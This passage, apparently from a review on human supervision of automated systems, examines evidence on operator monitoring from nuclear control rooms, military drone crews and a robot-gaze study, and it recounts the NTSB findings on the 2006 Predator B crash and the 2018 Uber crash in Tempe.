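These experiments kept people fairly busy, but a simulation that Mary Cummings and colleagues reported in 2013 gave participants little to do. They supervised several unmanned vehicles for four hours and needed to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted for almost half the session.

Distraction didn't always lead to poor results. The best performer spent most of the four hours attending to the vehicles, sometimes while doing something else. But the runner-up scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time. This person kept switching back to the vehicles, often enough to help the automation when necessary.

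Cummings and colleagues took this as a sign that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. That is more realistic than expecting anyone to stare at a quiet screen for four hours, but one successful participant is weak evidence for a strategy. That person may simply have been good enough at the task to do well despite more distraction.

How well it works to look every few minutes also depends on the kind of problem. If vehicles need help every 10 to 30 minutes and can wait a little, these looks will catch nearly every problem, and the regular tasks give people a reason to keep looking. If a car drifts over a lane line for two seconds once in a month, the drift is likely to fall between looks, and it is too rare to give people a reason to keep looking.

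Even the quietest version of this experiment required input about eight times in four hours, and the other studies were far busier. Mutzenich's 52 drivers made 60 decisions in a visit of at most 45 minutes. When Schrank and colleagues added the digit task, the car's request came 25 seconds into each run. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the hazard came after about ten seconds, and a sound signalled it. Wang and colleagues note that longer and slower sessions remain to be tested. The Scania employees had a researcher beside them and were describing what they were doing, which would keep most people awake.

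The SEEV model predicts that an operator who gets one difficult call in an eight-hour shift will look less and less often, whereas study participants who know that a hazard is coming have no reason to look less. Short daytime sessions also leave out the tiredness of a night shift and the habits operators form over months as they learn, for example, which alerts they can safely ignore.

Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that operators on a quiet shift would do somewhat worse in the same way, because they might make the opposite error. The people in Coventry who had only three cars intervened too readily, perhaps because they were looking for problems and had attention to spare. They might intervene too late with the same three cars at five in the morning, after a month without a fault.

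## What observers found in nuclear control rooms

In the 1990s, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns observed operators running real nuclear power plants on ordinary shifts, with no staged hazards, to see how they kept track of the plant. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, a summary of a talk about the project, Roth describes a common assumption that normal operation is calm, and that monitoring it is therefore much like a vigilance task.

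Unlike the people watching Mackworth's clock, the operators in nuclear control rooms were busy, largely because so much on their panels kept changing and they had to work out which changes mattered.

### Two older plants and a newer one

The project began at two Canadian plants, one with an old control room where nearly every instrument was analogue and permanently wired, and a newer one with slightly more computer technology. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators there for more than 200 hours. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes a second phase, in which they observed 11 operators for about 88 hours at a third plant with more automation and more computer displays. Both phases averaged roughly one shift per operator.

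A nuclear control room typically has hundreds of indicators, and operators could in principle follow thousands of measurements. *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) lists where the operators at the first two plants got their information. Nearly all of them checked the panels and screens regularly. Alarms appeared as lines of text in chronological order, with a sound to draw attention. Operators also talked to the outgoing shift and to colleagues out in the plant, and read the logs and the binders that recorded longer-lasting problems. They gained some of their background knowledge by walking through the plant.

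Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, reports Vicente's description of a Canadian plant with four reactors and one large, open control room. A single operator ran each reactor with the help of support staff, and could also see the panels and alarms of the other three.

### Too much change

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, concluded that monitoring was hard mainly because operators had to pick out the changes that mattered from a noisy background and follow them up, rather than because they had to spot a faint sign of trouble on an otherwise quiet panel.

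"Noisy" here refers to the information, not the sound. Kluge writes that visitors to a control room first notice how quiet it is.

Much of the noise came from the state of the plant. In their account of the study, Su and Yurcik report that at any time some component or instrument was missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair. Operators therefore had no fixed idea of normal to compare the readings with. A reading of zero flow through a cooling pump, for example, is serious if the pump should be running but correct if fitters have taken it apart. In Mackworth's test, by contrast, a skip of the clock hand always meant the same thing.

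The alarms made this worse because the same alarm could come up whether a component had failed or a technician was working on it, so operators spent a lot of time sorting alarms. If 40 alarms come up in a shift and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours. An operator who recognises 38 of them as the result of known repairs and tests needs only six minutes to check the other two. But this depends on knowing exactly which jobs are under way, and the operator could easily mistake a real failure for one of the 38 if the failed pump was due for testing.

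The instruments were packed so closely that operators had trouble reading from a distance how near a value was to its limit. They had to read the instruments one after another and remember the values.

In Endsley's terms, much of this difficulty lies in comprehension, although perception suffers too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) treats perception ("detecting and noticing") and comprehension ("understanding and sensemaking") as separate functions that can fail for different reasons. The distinction is useful for analysing errors, but in a noisy control room each depends on the other, because operators have to understand what the plant is doing to know which changes matter.

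### Finishing the design

Operators at both of the first two plants dealt with the noise partly by altering their control rooms, although the plants had different equipment. Roth calls this "finishing the design".

Some of their strategies made important information stand out. An operator who needs to follow one chart recorder in a row of identical ones can leave its door open, so that it is easy to pick out from across the room. Operators can also stretch the scale of a trend display to reveal a small change that would otherwise look like a flat line.

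Other strategies removed meaningless changes. If the level in a tank sits just below its alarm limit, every ripple sets off the alarm. Raising the limit slightly stops these false alarms, and a real rise will still set off the alarm.

Operators also adapted existing equipment to give them information the designers had not provided. For example, an operator who wants to fill a tank only to 80 per cent might temporarily lower its alarm setting from 95 per cent to 78. The alarm then signals that filling is nearly done instead of warning of a fault. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, cite the Canadian operators' changes to set-points and alarm levels as a sign that how operators monitor a plant can differ considerably from what the rules prescribe.

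Finally, operators left themselves reminders. An operator might put a note beside a switch to come back to a valve in 40 minutes, which is easy to forget after phone calls and a shift change. Mumaw and colleagues describe this practice as moving some of the mental work onto the interface.

These strategies suggest a way to extend the SEEV model. The nuclear operators changed two of its factors, salience and effort, which analysts often treat as properties of the equipment. An operator who expects to neglect a gauge during a busy hour can make it more noticeable beforehand, counteracting the neglect the model would otherwise predict.

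The same changes can also cause trouble. The next shift will get a meaningless warning if nobody resets the tank alarm from 78 per cent, and a real warning will come late if nobody resets a limit that an operator has raised. A private reminder is little use to a relief operator who doesn't know what it refers to. The field studies describe how operators adapted the interface, but they don't measure how often an adaptation misled someone. Carvalho and colleagues say it is unresolved whether some departures from procedure improve safety.

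### How knowledge directs monitoring

The researchers combined their observations in a model of monitoring, in which reading an instrument comes fairly late.

An alarm or a routine check can prompt an operator to monitor, but the prompt is often something the operator already knows about the plant, so the researchers call such monitoring knowledge-driven. The operator then decides what to find out, such as whether a repair has worked, a likely problem has started or an odd reading is real. That question determines which instruments are relevant and what they should show under present conditions.

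The operator may next adapt the interface to make the answer easier to get, then reads the instrument, calls a colleague or sends somebody to look. If the answer fits the operator's picture of the plant, the operator keeps that picture. Otherwise, the operator has to find out whether the instrument or the picture is wrong. In both cases, the resulting picture helps the operator decide what to check next.

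Suppose the day shift has repaired a pump and the night operator restarts it. The operator knows the repair may have left air in the pipe, and expects the flow to fluctuate for ten minutes and then settle. They put the flow on a trend display with a stretched scale, deal with something else, and look again after ten minutes. No alarm has sounded, but the flow is still fluctuating, so they check the current drawn by the pump's motor and ask a field operator to listen to the pump. Someone who didn't know about the repair would have had no reason to check the flow at that moment, and might not have known whether the fluctuation was normal.

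The nuclear operators' monitoring was very different from the passive watching in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. The operators also left much of the control to automatic systems, but they still had to make many decisions about their monitoring, such as what to check and what to ignore. That may be why they stayed involved, although the field studies can't establish it.

The model also helps explain why it is hard to join a situation late. Operators who have just arrived do not yet have a mental picture of the plant to guide their questions, so they rely more on alarms and on whatever looks odd. A remote operator who answers a call from a stopped car also starts without a picture of the situation, and better cameras will supply only part of it.

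A weakness of knowledge-driven monitoring is that operators tend to check only for problems they can imagine, as the Bangalore crash may illustrate. An operator with a false belief about the plant could be just as active as a colleague with a correct one, but spend the shift checking for the wrong problems. Alarms should alert operators to problems they haven't thought of, but many of the alarms in these plants were uninformative.

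### The computerised plant

Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) found in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* that operators at the third plant used many of the same strategies as those at the first two, but usually carried them out differently. In an older control room, an operator might mark a gauge or leave a recorder door open. With computer displays, an operator might instead create a trend graph of the same measurement and leave it on one of the screens.

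Operators in the two kinds of room also had opposite problems. A hard-wired panel always shows the same things in the same places, so when the work calls for something else, operators have to add possibilities that the designers left out. A computer system can show the same data in many ways, so operators have to narrow these down to the few displays that suit the situation. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes this as expanding the degrees of freedom in the older rooms and reducing them in the newer one.

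Operators need to know the interface as well as the plant to narrow down the displays. An operator may know exactly which two temperatures to compare but not which menu leads to them or how to put them on one graph. The researchers concluded that computerised control rooms demand more knowledge of the interface than hard-wired ones. This demand could itself cause errors, because an operator who can't find a display quickly may settle for a less useful one.

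Kluge describes a related problem, the keyhole effect. An operator who sees a large plant through a few screens at a time can lose the overview or get lost among the displays. Some systems have 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overviews. A wall of instruments is cluttered, but everything on it stays in view, including things the operator hasn't thought to check. Colleagues can see the wall too, but they may not be able to tell from across the room which of 1,000 displays an operator has open.

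Operators at the third plant also kept their workload manageable. For example, an operator might put off a routine test until a colleague had finished a repair, or ask for another person before starting something complicated. Most laboratory experiments don't let participants use this skill. When an experimenter sets the pace, participants can't rearrange the work to protect their monitoring, so they may do worse than they would on the job.

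Remote operators' work may be closer to laboratory conditions in this respect. A control centre can choose when to do paperwork or launch a drone, but it can't choose when a car gets stuck at a junction, and it can't delay its response while traffic is waiting behind the car.

The differences at the third plant can't all be attributed to computers, because it also had more automation and presumably its own training, habits and design. With one such plant and 11 operators, the researchers couldn't separate these influences. The finding that operators used much the same strategies at all the plants is more reliable, because it held despite these differences.

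### What the studies say about passive monitoring

The researchers found skilled operators who had made monitoring active, and they questioned whether vigilance was the right way to think about the job. They did not find operators staring at panels and missing faults, so citing these studies as field evidence that passive monitoring fails would misread them.

If operators keep track of a plant by asking questions and adapting the interface, an interface that prevents this should be a greater risk than monitoring itself. For example, a remote operator might be unable to silence an alert about a sensor fault that engineers already know about, or to set a temporary warning for one drone with a weak battery. The operator would then have to remember more and sort through more irrelevant alerts.

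This is a reasonable inference, but the field studies don't test it. A test would have to compare how much similar operators miss with and without the freedom to adapt their displays. Operators may also have adapted the control rooms because the original designs were poor. Roth's phrase implies this, since only an incomplete design needs finishing. If so, operators might do better with a well-designed interface they can't change than with a poor one they can.

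The studies also don't show that active monitoring works well. They don't report a detection rate, so the operators could have caught 99 per cent of important changes or 70 per cent. Laboratory researchers measure such rates, but usually without the context that operators rely on. The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to. The nuclear operators could have been solving problems all night and still have become slower to notice a gauge unrelated to those problems.

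Carvalho and colleagues recorded an incident in which active reasoning went wrong. They observed five crews for 40 hours, spending 24 hours in a working plant and 16 in a simulator. During a shutdown, one crew needed a boiler to supply steam. The previous shift had worked on boiler 1, and the completed work permit correctly indicated that it was available. But the operator responsible had heard from field staff about a scaffold near it, doubted that it was ready, and chose boiler 2, which failed to start. The supervisor sent the operator to look, and half an hour later the operator returned and confirmed that boiler 1 could be used despite the scaffold.

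The operator was engaged and attentive but gave more weight to a true but irrelevant fact than to a correct record. A noisy background makes this kind of error likely. The crew still recovered because someone could go and look.

Having researchers in the room may also have affected what people did. An operator with an observer nearby has a reason to look busy and someone to explain things to, and either could keep the operator attentive. Carvalho and colleagues had up to four analysts in the control room, as well as three cameras and a recorder in each licensed operator's pocket. In interviews, operators may be more likely to describe clever strategies they are proud of than a dull hour when they stopped looking. Still, the Canadian researchers could see some adaptations themselves, and operators are unlikely to have invented so many for the researchers' benefit.

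### How far the findings travel

The Canadian researchers observed plants in normal operation, but not for long enough to learn much about rare events. Observations at the three plants totalled about 288 hours. If a serious fault occurred on average once in 1,000 hours, observers would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing one in that time. The findings therefore show how operators cope with constant minor trouble, which is most of their work, but not how quickly they would recognise a serious fault.

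*Operator monitoring during normal operations* nevertheless presents the model as equally suited to emergencies. Carvalho and colleagues' recording of a shutdown gives some support for extending it at least to busier periods. The foreman was supposed to read instructions aloud while two operators carried them out, but he visited their workstations nearly 40 times in two hours. The schedule also called for instrument tests just after the reactor stopped, but the test procedure required a cold reactor, and cooling would take at least six more hours. The supervisor began working out which conditions the tests really needed. This was problem-solving too, though contradictory paperwork caused some of the problems.

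In a severe emergency, however, operators cannot follow up unexpected readings one by one. Kluge cites an estimate that a serious failure could make 500 warning indicators change in the first minute, or more than eight a second. Operators in simulated emergencies work from highly prescriptive written procedures (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), so the procedures determine much of what they check.

The strategies also depend on experience, which the Canadian operators had. A newcomer may silence an alarm without knowing enough to tell whether it is meaningless. Training can teach some of this, but operators also learn it by seeing the same plant behave in the same ways over years. A new remote driving service has few people with that kind of experience, and each software update may change how the vehicles behave.

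Perhaps the largest difference is that people can walk around a nuclear plant. Kluge ranks the nuclear process as less visible than those in refineries and steelworks, but operators can visit much of the equipment or send a colleague to check a doubtful reading. Kluge also lists walking through the unit as a way for operators to keep a feel for the process. Someone supervising a car from another city can't do any of this. If the camera picture is ambiguous, they can compare it with the laser ranging, but to check it without relying on the vehicle's sensors, they have to ask a passenger, if there is one, or wait for a recovery crew.

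## What observers found among drone crews

A drone crew learns about its aircraft from instruments, cameras and other people. In the 2000s Jill Drury, of the American research organisation MITRE, and several co-workers watched military crews to find out what they needed to know and when they didn't know it. The nuclear researchers had described ordinary shifts, but Drury looked for breakdowns, occasions when operators have trouble completing the task or find that events do not match their expectations.

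### What a drone operator needs to know

Drury's work on awareness began with ground robots. In 2003 Drury, Jean Scholtz and Holly Yanco published a framework with five parts: what people know about the robots, what people know about one another, the information robots hold about people's commands, the information robots hold about other robots' plans, and people's grasp of the overall mission. The framework also covered how certain people can be of what they know. An operator who knows that a robot's reported position may be off by 20 metres will leave more room than one who takes the figure as exact.

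In *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness* (2006), Drury, Riek and Rackliffe adapted the framework to drones. They found Endsley's definition too broad for measuring what drone operators knew, because "elements in the environment" includes a mountain, a gust of wind and a colleague at another control station. An operator may know exactly how high the drone is above the ground but not realise that it is about to hit another drone. It is more useful to tell a designer that this operator knew about the terrain but nothing about other aircraft than to rate the operator's situation awareness as good or bad.

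Drury and colleagues drew up their list of what operators need to know by watching and interviewing operators, and by flying four drones of their own. The first item is the drone's position in three dimensions relative to points on the ground, terrain, other aircraft and any target. Operators also need to know where it will be shortly, so that they have time to avoid hazards. Weather is a separate item because a thunderstorm or strong wind can force a drone to change course or land at once. The list also includes the drone's health, meaning whether anything is malfunctioning, and its status, which covers other settings such as which camera is in use.

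Operators also have to know the drone's mission and how much of it the drone has completed. They need a working idea of its logic, meaning how it is programmed to respond to events. This understanding includes much of what other researchers call mode awareness. Finally, they have to judge how far to trust the drone, which depends on how likely it is to carry out commands correctly and send back accurate data.

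Endsley's three levels describe how far an operator's understanding goes, while this list describes what that understanding is about. In the power-line flight, the operator who missed the coming headwind failed at comprehension and projection, and the subject was the weather. A display of the remaining range that accounts for the wind might help that operator, but another battery gauge would not.

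People outside a drone's crew need some of the same information as the crew. An air traffic controller needs to know where the drone is and where it is going, but its condition matters mainly if it has to make an emergency landing. The pilot of a nearby aircraft needs to know the drone's position when one of them may have to change course. Both need to know how far they can trust this information. Drury and Stacey Scott developed this line of work into the Human-UAV Awareness Framework in 2008.

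### Awareness in both directions

Endsley's definition grew out of air traffic control and, as Drury and colleagues read it, assumes that the person is the only intelligent part of the system that needs information about the rest. A drone also needs correct information about what its operator wants. Drury and colleagues call this the drone's side of awareness, although this only means that the drone has the right commands and limits in memory. The commands include course, altitude, speed, which sensors to use and how much the drone may do without approval. The limits include fail-safe rules that may override a command, such as returning to base if the radio link fails.

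Operators predict what a drone will do partly from the commands they believe they have given it. Suppose a crew moves the landing point two kilometres because a lorry has parked on the old one, but the radio link is weak and the update never arrives. The operator may still be right about the drone's position, battery and fail-safe rule. If the link then fails completely, the drone will fly home as the operator expects, but it will land at the old point, where the lorry is parked. To spot this problem, the operator has to see which commands the drone has received, because a display of sent commands would show the new landing point.

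The number of these relationships grows quickly with the size of the team. One operator and one drone have two, one in each direction. Two two-person crews, each with one drone, have 30, because each of the six people and drones may need information about the other five. Most will not matter at any given moment, but a display designed for one operator and one drone leaves out nearly all 30.

### Ten days with the Desert Hawk

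Drury and colleagues tested their list on notes they had already taken at a ten-day training course, where seven US Air Force personnel were learning to operate the Desert Hawk, a 7-pound foam aircraft with a 4-foot wingspan. None of the trainees had flown a drone or a radio-controlled aeroplane before. The Desert Hawk usually flew itself between waypoints (positions set in advance), but its pilot could give it new ones or fly it by hand. On each flight, one trainee acted as pilot and supervised the aircraft from a laptop, while another watched the pictures from its sensors. The trainees took turns in these roles.

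The researchers went through the occasions when a pilot had trouble completing the mission and decided what the pilot had not known.

| What happened | What the pilot did not know enough about |
|---|---|
| Wind destabilised the aircraft too fast for the pilot to take control, and it crashed | Weather, logic |
| The aircraft crashed after a weather-related problem during landing | Weather |
| The aircraft crashed when the pilot did not know the wind speed | Weather |
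| A control surface stuck, the aircraft would not level and it crashed | Logic, trust |
| The aircraft stayed in an orbit without its operator noticing | Logic, mission progress |
| Two crews shouted and ran across the room to avoid collisions at night | The other crew's activities, position, mission progress |
| The pilot chose a landing zone on top of a building | Position, now and soon |
| The pilot had difficulty locating the launch point | Position |
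| Operators forgot that one camera reversed the controls (many similar incidents) | Position, now and soon |
| Two displays disagreed about altitude and gave a wrong GPS status (many similar incidents) | Health, position, mission progress |

Of these cases, the aircraft stuck in an orbit is the closest to the usual picture of a supervisor who has lost track. It should have flown on to its last waypoints but kept circling, and the student did not realise. Circling is normal for a surveillance drone, so nothing on the screen may have looked wrong. If the plan were, for example, to circle three times, at a minute each, and then move on, a stuck aircraft and a working one would fly the same path for the first three minutes. After that, only someone who knew that the aircraft should have left could tell that something was wrong.

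An operator can miss an aircraft stuck in an orbit even while watching closely. The SEEV model predicts that a sudden change will attract attention, but here the fault was that nothing changed. A display that counted how long the next waypoint was overdue would have given the student something to notice. The student also did not understand the aircraft's logic well enough, according to Drury and colleagues, and might not have known how to free it from the orbit after spotting the problem.

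The camera trouble came from a mirror that inverted the image from one of the sensors, an infrared camera, so the camera controls worked in reverse. The interface did not make it clear enough which sensor was in use, so operators had to remember. Someone who forgot and tried to centre a truck at the edge of the picture would push it out of view. Like the operator at the rescue competition who forgot that the robot's camera was facing left, these trainees had a clear picture but were wrong about how it related to the world. Software that swapped the controls whenever the infrared camera was on would have removed the need to remember.

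The two crews at night knew what information they were missing. They were flying two aircraft from two ground stations, and each station's screen was designed to show only the aircraft it controlled. Neither crew could see how close together the aircraft were, or where and when the other one would land, so they shouted questions and ran back and forth between the stations. This worked for two aircraft controlled from one room, but it would not have worked for crews in different buildings or for ten aircraft.

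The classification in the table is uncertain because the researchers who made the list also sorted the incidents, and someone else might have sorted them differently. They use the Desert Hawk's choice of camera as their example of "status", yet they put the camera mix-ups under "position", reasoning that operators could not predict where their commands would point the camera. They did not put the conflicting displays under "trust", although their definition of trust includes whether the data are accurate. They also recorded only what information the pilots lacked, not what the aircraft lacked, so the incidents don't test their idea that awareness runs both ways. The stuck orbit might have been an example of the aircraft lacking information, if it had failed to store its last waypoints.

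A collection of breakdowns also leaves out the flights that went well. Drury and colleagues recommended adding wind speed to the display, which suggests that pilots lacked it on most flights, including the ones that ended safely. If so, its absence alone doesn't explain why some aircraft crashed and others didn't. The wind itself and the aircraft's light weight must also have contributed. Drury and colleagues acknowledge that better information would not have prevented every problem. For example, a pilot who understood the autopilot perfectly might still have crashed if a control surface was stuck.

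They suggested a more thorough method, checking what pilots knew at set intervals throughout a flight, with SAGAT questions if the flight was simulated. Researchers could then count how often pilots lacked each kind of information and how often that led to trouble. In *Framework for assessing situational awareness in Beyond Visual Line of Sight UAV*, Maben, Jena and colleagues (2025) built a simulator to test operators flying drones out of their sight, and it would suit such a study.

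### The wrong airstrip

The Desert Hawk pilots mostly lacked information that nobody nearby could give them. During a military exercise with a larger drone, the Pioneer, people 30 feet away had the right information, but the crew did not accept it. *Using Ethnography for Understanding Team Decision-Making in a Time-Sensitive Military Setting* (Drury, 2005) describes the incident minute by minute.

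Aircraft were going to bomb buildings beside an abandoned airstrip, and the Pioneer drone would film the result. Three officers controlled the drone from a truck-mounted shelter about 6 feet by 8. It had only two chairs, so the mission commander, a major, sat on a shelf behind the pilot. In a nearby tent, five people watched the same video to assess the damage. The bombs were due at 15:45, although a chat message had suggested 15:30 and nobody had settled which was right.

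At 15:28 a master sergeant in the tent said that the video seemed to show the southern airstrip instead of the northern one. The northern strip lay at the foot of a ridge, and he could see no ridge. He pointed out the mismatch on a wall map to the lieutenant in charge of the tent's work, who quickly agreed.

A staff sergeant radioed the shelter but had said only a few words when the major told her they were too busy to listen. She was far below him in rank, so she answered "yes, sir" and ended the call. The lieutenant then went to tell them in person. By 15:37 the crew had the message but didn't believe it. The officer operating the camera said the ridge wasn't in the picture because the drone was directly above it.

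By 15:40 the slow-flying Pioneer could no longer reach the other airstrip in time. A minute later the crew swung the camera north and zoomed in, and the correct airstrip came into view, 13 minutes after the master sergeant's remark. At 15:45 the camera showed the first building disappear in smoke.

A staff sergeant later explained how the crew had lost their position. The moving map they normally relied on heavily to show where the drone was had broken, so they had to work out its position from speed, heading and time while crossing grid zones with different numbering. The wall map was in kilometres, but the distances on the video were in nautical miles. Anyone who mistook five nautical miles for five kilometres would have been more than four kilometres out. The crew were also having trouble with the radio link, and the drone had drifted south as they flew it back and forth to recover the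 signal.

The camera operator's explanation was plausible, but the picture could not confirm it, because the ridge would be out of view whether the drone was above it or over the wrong airstrip. Swinging the camera round could show which was true in a few seconds. Drury sees this as an example of the common tendency to look for evidence that confirms a belief rather than evidence against it.

The episode also complicates Norman's suggestion that conversation keeps a crew in the loop. The people in the tent did everything his talkative first officer would have done, and they were right. Their warning failed at first because the crew were busy and the caller was junior, and then because the crew had a ready answer to it. Drury recommended visibly marking how urgent each message was, so that people would pay attention to urgent ones whatever the sender's rank. That would have helped with the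 radio call but probably not with the ridge. The crew were also lucky that the master sergeant was watching. He was in the tent to assess the exercise, and on a real mission he might not have been there.

People further away knew even less. An order to return to base reached the tent by chat just as the bombs were falling. The lieutenant passed it on and later learned that the reason was electromagnetic interference. An hour later, people in the tent were saying that cargo aircraft had been passing through. People at a distant command centre said the Pioneer might get too close to some F-5 fighters, but nobody in the tent or the shelter had known of any F-5s nearby.

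Staff at the command centre thought the crew were ignoring the order, because the video still showed the airstrip. The drone had turned for home, and the crew were zooming in further and further to keep the camera on the buildings. The video was live and accurate, but staff assumed the aircraft was heading where the camera pointed. Chat messages were taking up to nine minutes to arrive, so the reply from the tent did not clear up the confusion.

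### Missing information and tired people

Missing information, unfamiliar logic and poor communication account for most of these failures more directly than fading attention from boredom or a long watch would. A reversed control can cause a fresh operator to make a mistake in the first minute of a shift. Even an alert pilot can't read the wind speed if the screen doesn't show it. The night crews who were running across the room were busy, and so was the Pioneer's crew, who lost their position while dealing with a failing radio link.

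Neither study measured tiredness. Drury and colleagues' list has no entry for it, so if the student with the circling aircraft had been daydreaming, the table would still show a lack of awareness of mission progress. It was 90 degrees Fahrenheit at the Pioneer exercise, and most of the personnel had been sleeping in tents for more than a week. People in that state may be slower to give up a mistaken idea. Drury does not suggest that this happened, but the notes don't rule it out.

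The observers were also unlikely to see much boredom. Seven beginners being watched by researchers on a ten-day course had good reason to pay attention, and the Pioneer observation covered two hours around a bombing. Operators who had already flown hundreds of uneventful flights would be a better test. Beginners also make mistakes that they may stop making with practice, such as forgetting which camera reverses the controls. Experienced crews would probably have fewer breakdowns of that kind, and perhaps more that come from not looking.

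A weakness of the Pioneer account is that Drury was sitting in the tent, so its description of what the crew in the shelter were thinking comes from radio conversations and later explanations. Security rules prohibited recording, so the account rests on handwritten notes. Drury based recommendations on patterns across several such observations, not this one alone. One was to show operators more of the area around the drone, and in *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, Drury, Richer and colleagues went on to test video with stored terrain data added.

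These interfaces are about 20 years old, and a wind reading is easy to add to a screen, so the proportions in the table are a poor guide to what operators of newer drones don't know. Hidden logic may be harder to remove, since the more a drone does by itself, the more its operator has to understand.

### Asking people why they looked

Drury had to infer what operators were attending to from what they did and said. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded people's gaze and then asked them to explain it, much as Mumaw and Billman recommended. Twelve people each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working separately, in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway where the robots were searching for a missing person. The screen showed six pictures, three camera views for each robot. Afterwards the participants replayed some of the moments when their gaze had moved from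 one picture to another, and explained why they had left the first and gone to the second.

To find out what drew people from one robot to the other, Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score for each kind of activity:

attraction = share of gaze shifts arriving during the activity / share of time the activity occupied

If a robot spends 10 per cent of the session grasping objects, and 20 per cent of looks at it begin while it is grasping, grasping scores 2. A score of 1 means that an activity drew looks in proportion to its duration. Precise movements of the arm and gripper and actions with an obvious goal scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

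In interviews, participants described watching steadily when they could tell what a robot was trying to do. When they couldn't, according to Zhou and colleagues, their gaze had nothing to fix on and became passive. One participant got bored when a robot was stuck and became interested again when it seemed to have found a new object. Another said that most of the time they couldn't understand what the robot was trying to do.

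This is a problem for remote supervision because a stuck robot is often the one that needs help. Endsley and Kiris blamed poor understanding on passivity, but some of these participants seem to have become passive because they didn't understand. Each could make the other worse, and something similar may have happened to the student whose aircraft kept circling.

The evidence for this is slight. The participants were novices recruited on a university campus, they could not control the robots, and nobody tested whether they noticed a fault. Zhou and colleagues told them to talk aloud to the robots to stay focused, which may have changed where they looked and made boredom less likely. The participants also gave their explanations afterwards, and one could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had produced a false memory.

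The gaze records are more reliable than the explanations, and they suggest that where people looked depended on the scene as well as the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about which actions attracted attention was 0.24 across all 12 participants, but between 0.54 and 0.70 among the four who watched the same kind of scene. Even those four each saw a different stretch of video, so the study can't separate a person's habits from what the robots were doing at the time.

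## Accidents and incidents involving remote operators and safety drivers

The Desert Hawk crashes involved a small foam aircraft and are recorded mainly in researchers' notes. After a more serious accident, investigators can check an operator's account against recordings, data logs and wreckage. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, determines the probable cause of such accidents and recommends changes.

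The cases in this section include a drone that crashed after its pilot changed consoles, a test car whose safety driver was not watching the road, and a driverless taxi that passed a school bus after a remote assistant answered a question incorrectly.

### A change of consoles near Nogales

In April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a large propeller-driven drone, on night surveillance in southern Arizona. The pilot sat in a ground control station at an army airfield. The station had two almost identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew the drone from one while someone else, typically a Border Patrol agent, worked the camera from the other. Flight control could be switched between the two consoles.

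Each console had a condition lever, and the two levers looked alike. On the console flying the drone, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. That position had no effect on the engine until control of the drone switched to the camera console, and then it cut off the fuel.

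In the early hours of April 25, the pilot's console locked up. He later told investigators that he switched control to the camera console. A checklist required him to match the levers on the two consoles first, but he didn't use it. The camera console's lever stayed in the middle position, and the engine stopped.

The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground station so the drone would follow its routine for a lost radio link, which was to climb and fly a preset course until someone regained contact. He evidently knew the routine, but it couldn't work without engine power. The drone sank too low for direct radio contact and crashed at about 3:50 a.m., within 100 yards of a house, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007). Nobody on the ground was hurt.

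The case resembles the mode errors that Sarter and Woods described, because the same lever position had a different effect once control moved, although the lever looked no different. Distance probably made the error harder to spot, since a pilot on board would have heard and felt the engine stop. Fading attention is not an obvious explanation, even though the drone had been in the air for almost nine hours, because the lockup had just given the pilot an urgent problem.

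The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor in the control station. Customs and Border Protection had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The board also blamed repeated, unresolved console lockups, the manufacturer's maintenance procedures and the agency's poor oversight of its drone programme.

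Following the checklist would have saved the drone, but it required the pilot to correct a mismatch that the consoles' design had created, while also dealing with an equipment failure. The failure was also foreseeable. FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs* reports 16 lockups in the previous four months, about one a week. The drone also lost its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control, so controllers had less information about the drone when it became a danger to others.

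### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the automation failed. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash among those involving automated driving systems still in development.

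The board's full report, published in 2019, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour. It repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. It warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact.

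The driver was looking down until about a second before the collision. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's display. They found that her phone had been streaming a television programme, and concluded that it had distracted her throughout the trip. Her beliefs about the road ahead are unknown, but the car gave her no warning that anything was wrong.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would stop from that speed in about 57 metres, around half the distance at which the software first detected Herzberg, although a person might not have seen her so early in the dark.

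The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to prevent them from becoming complacent about the automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one.

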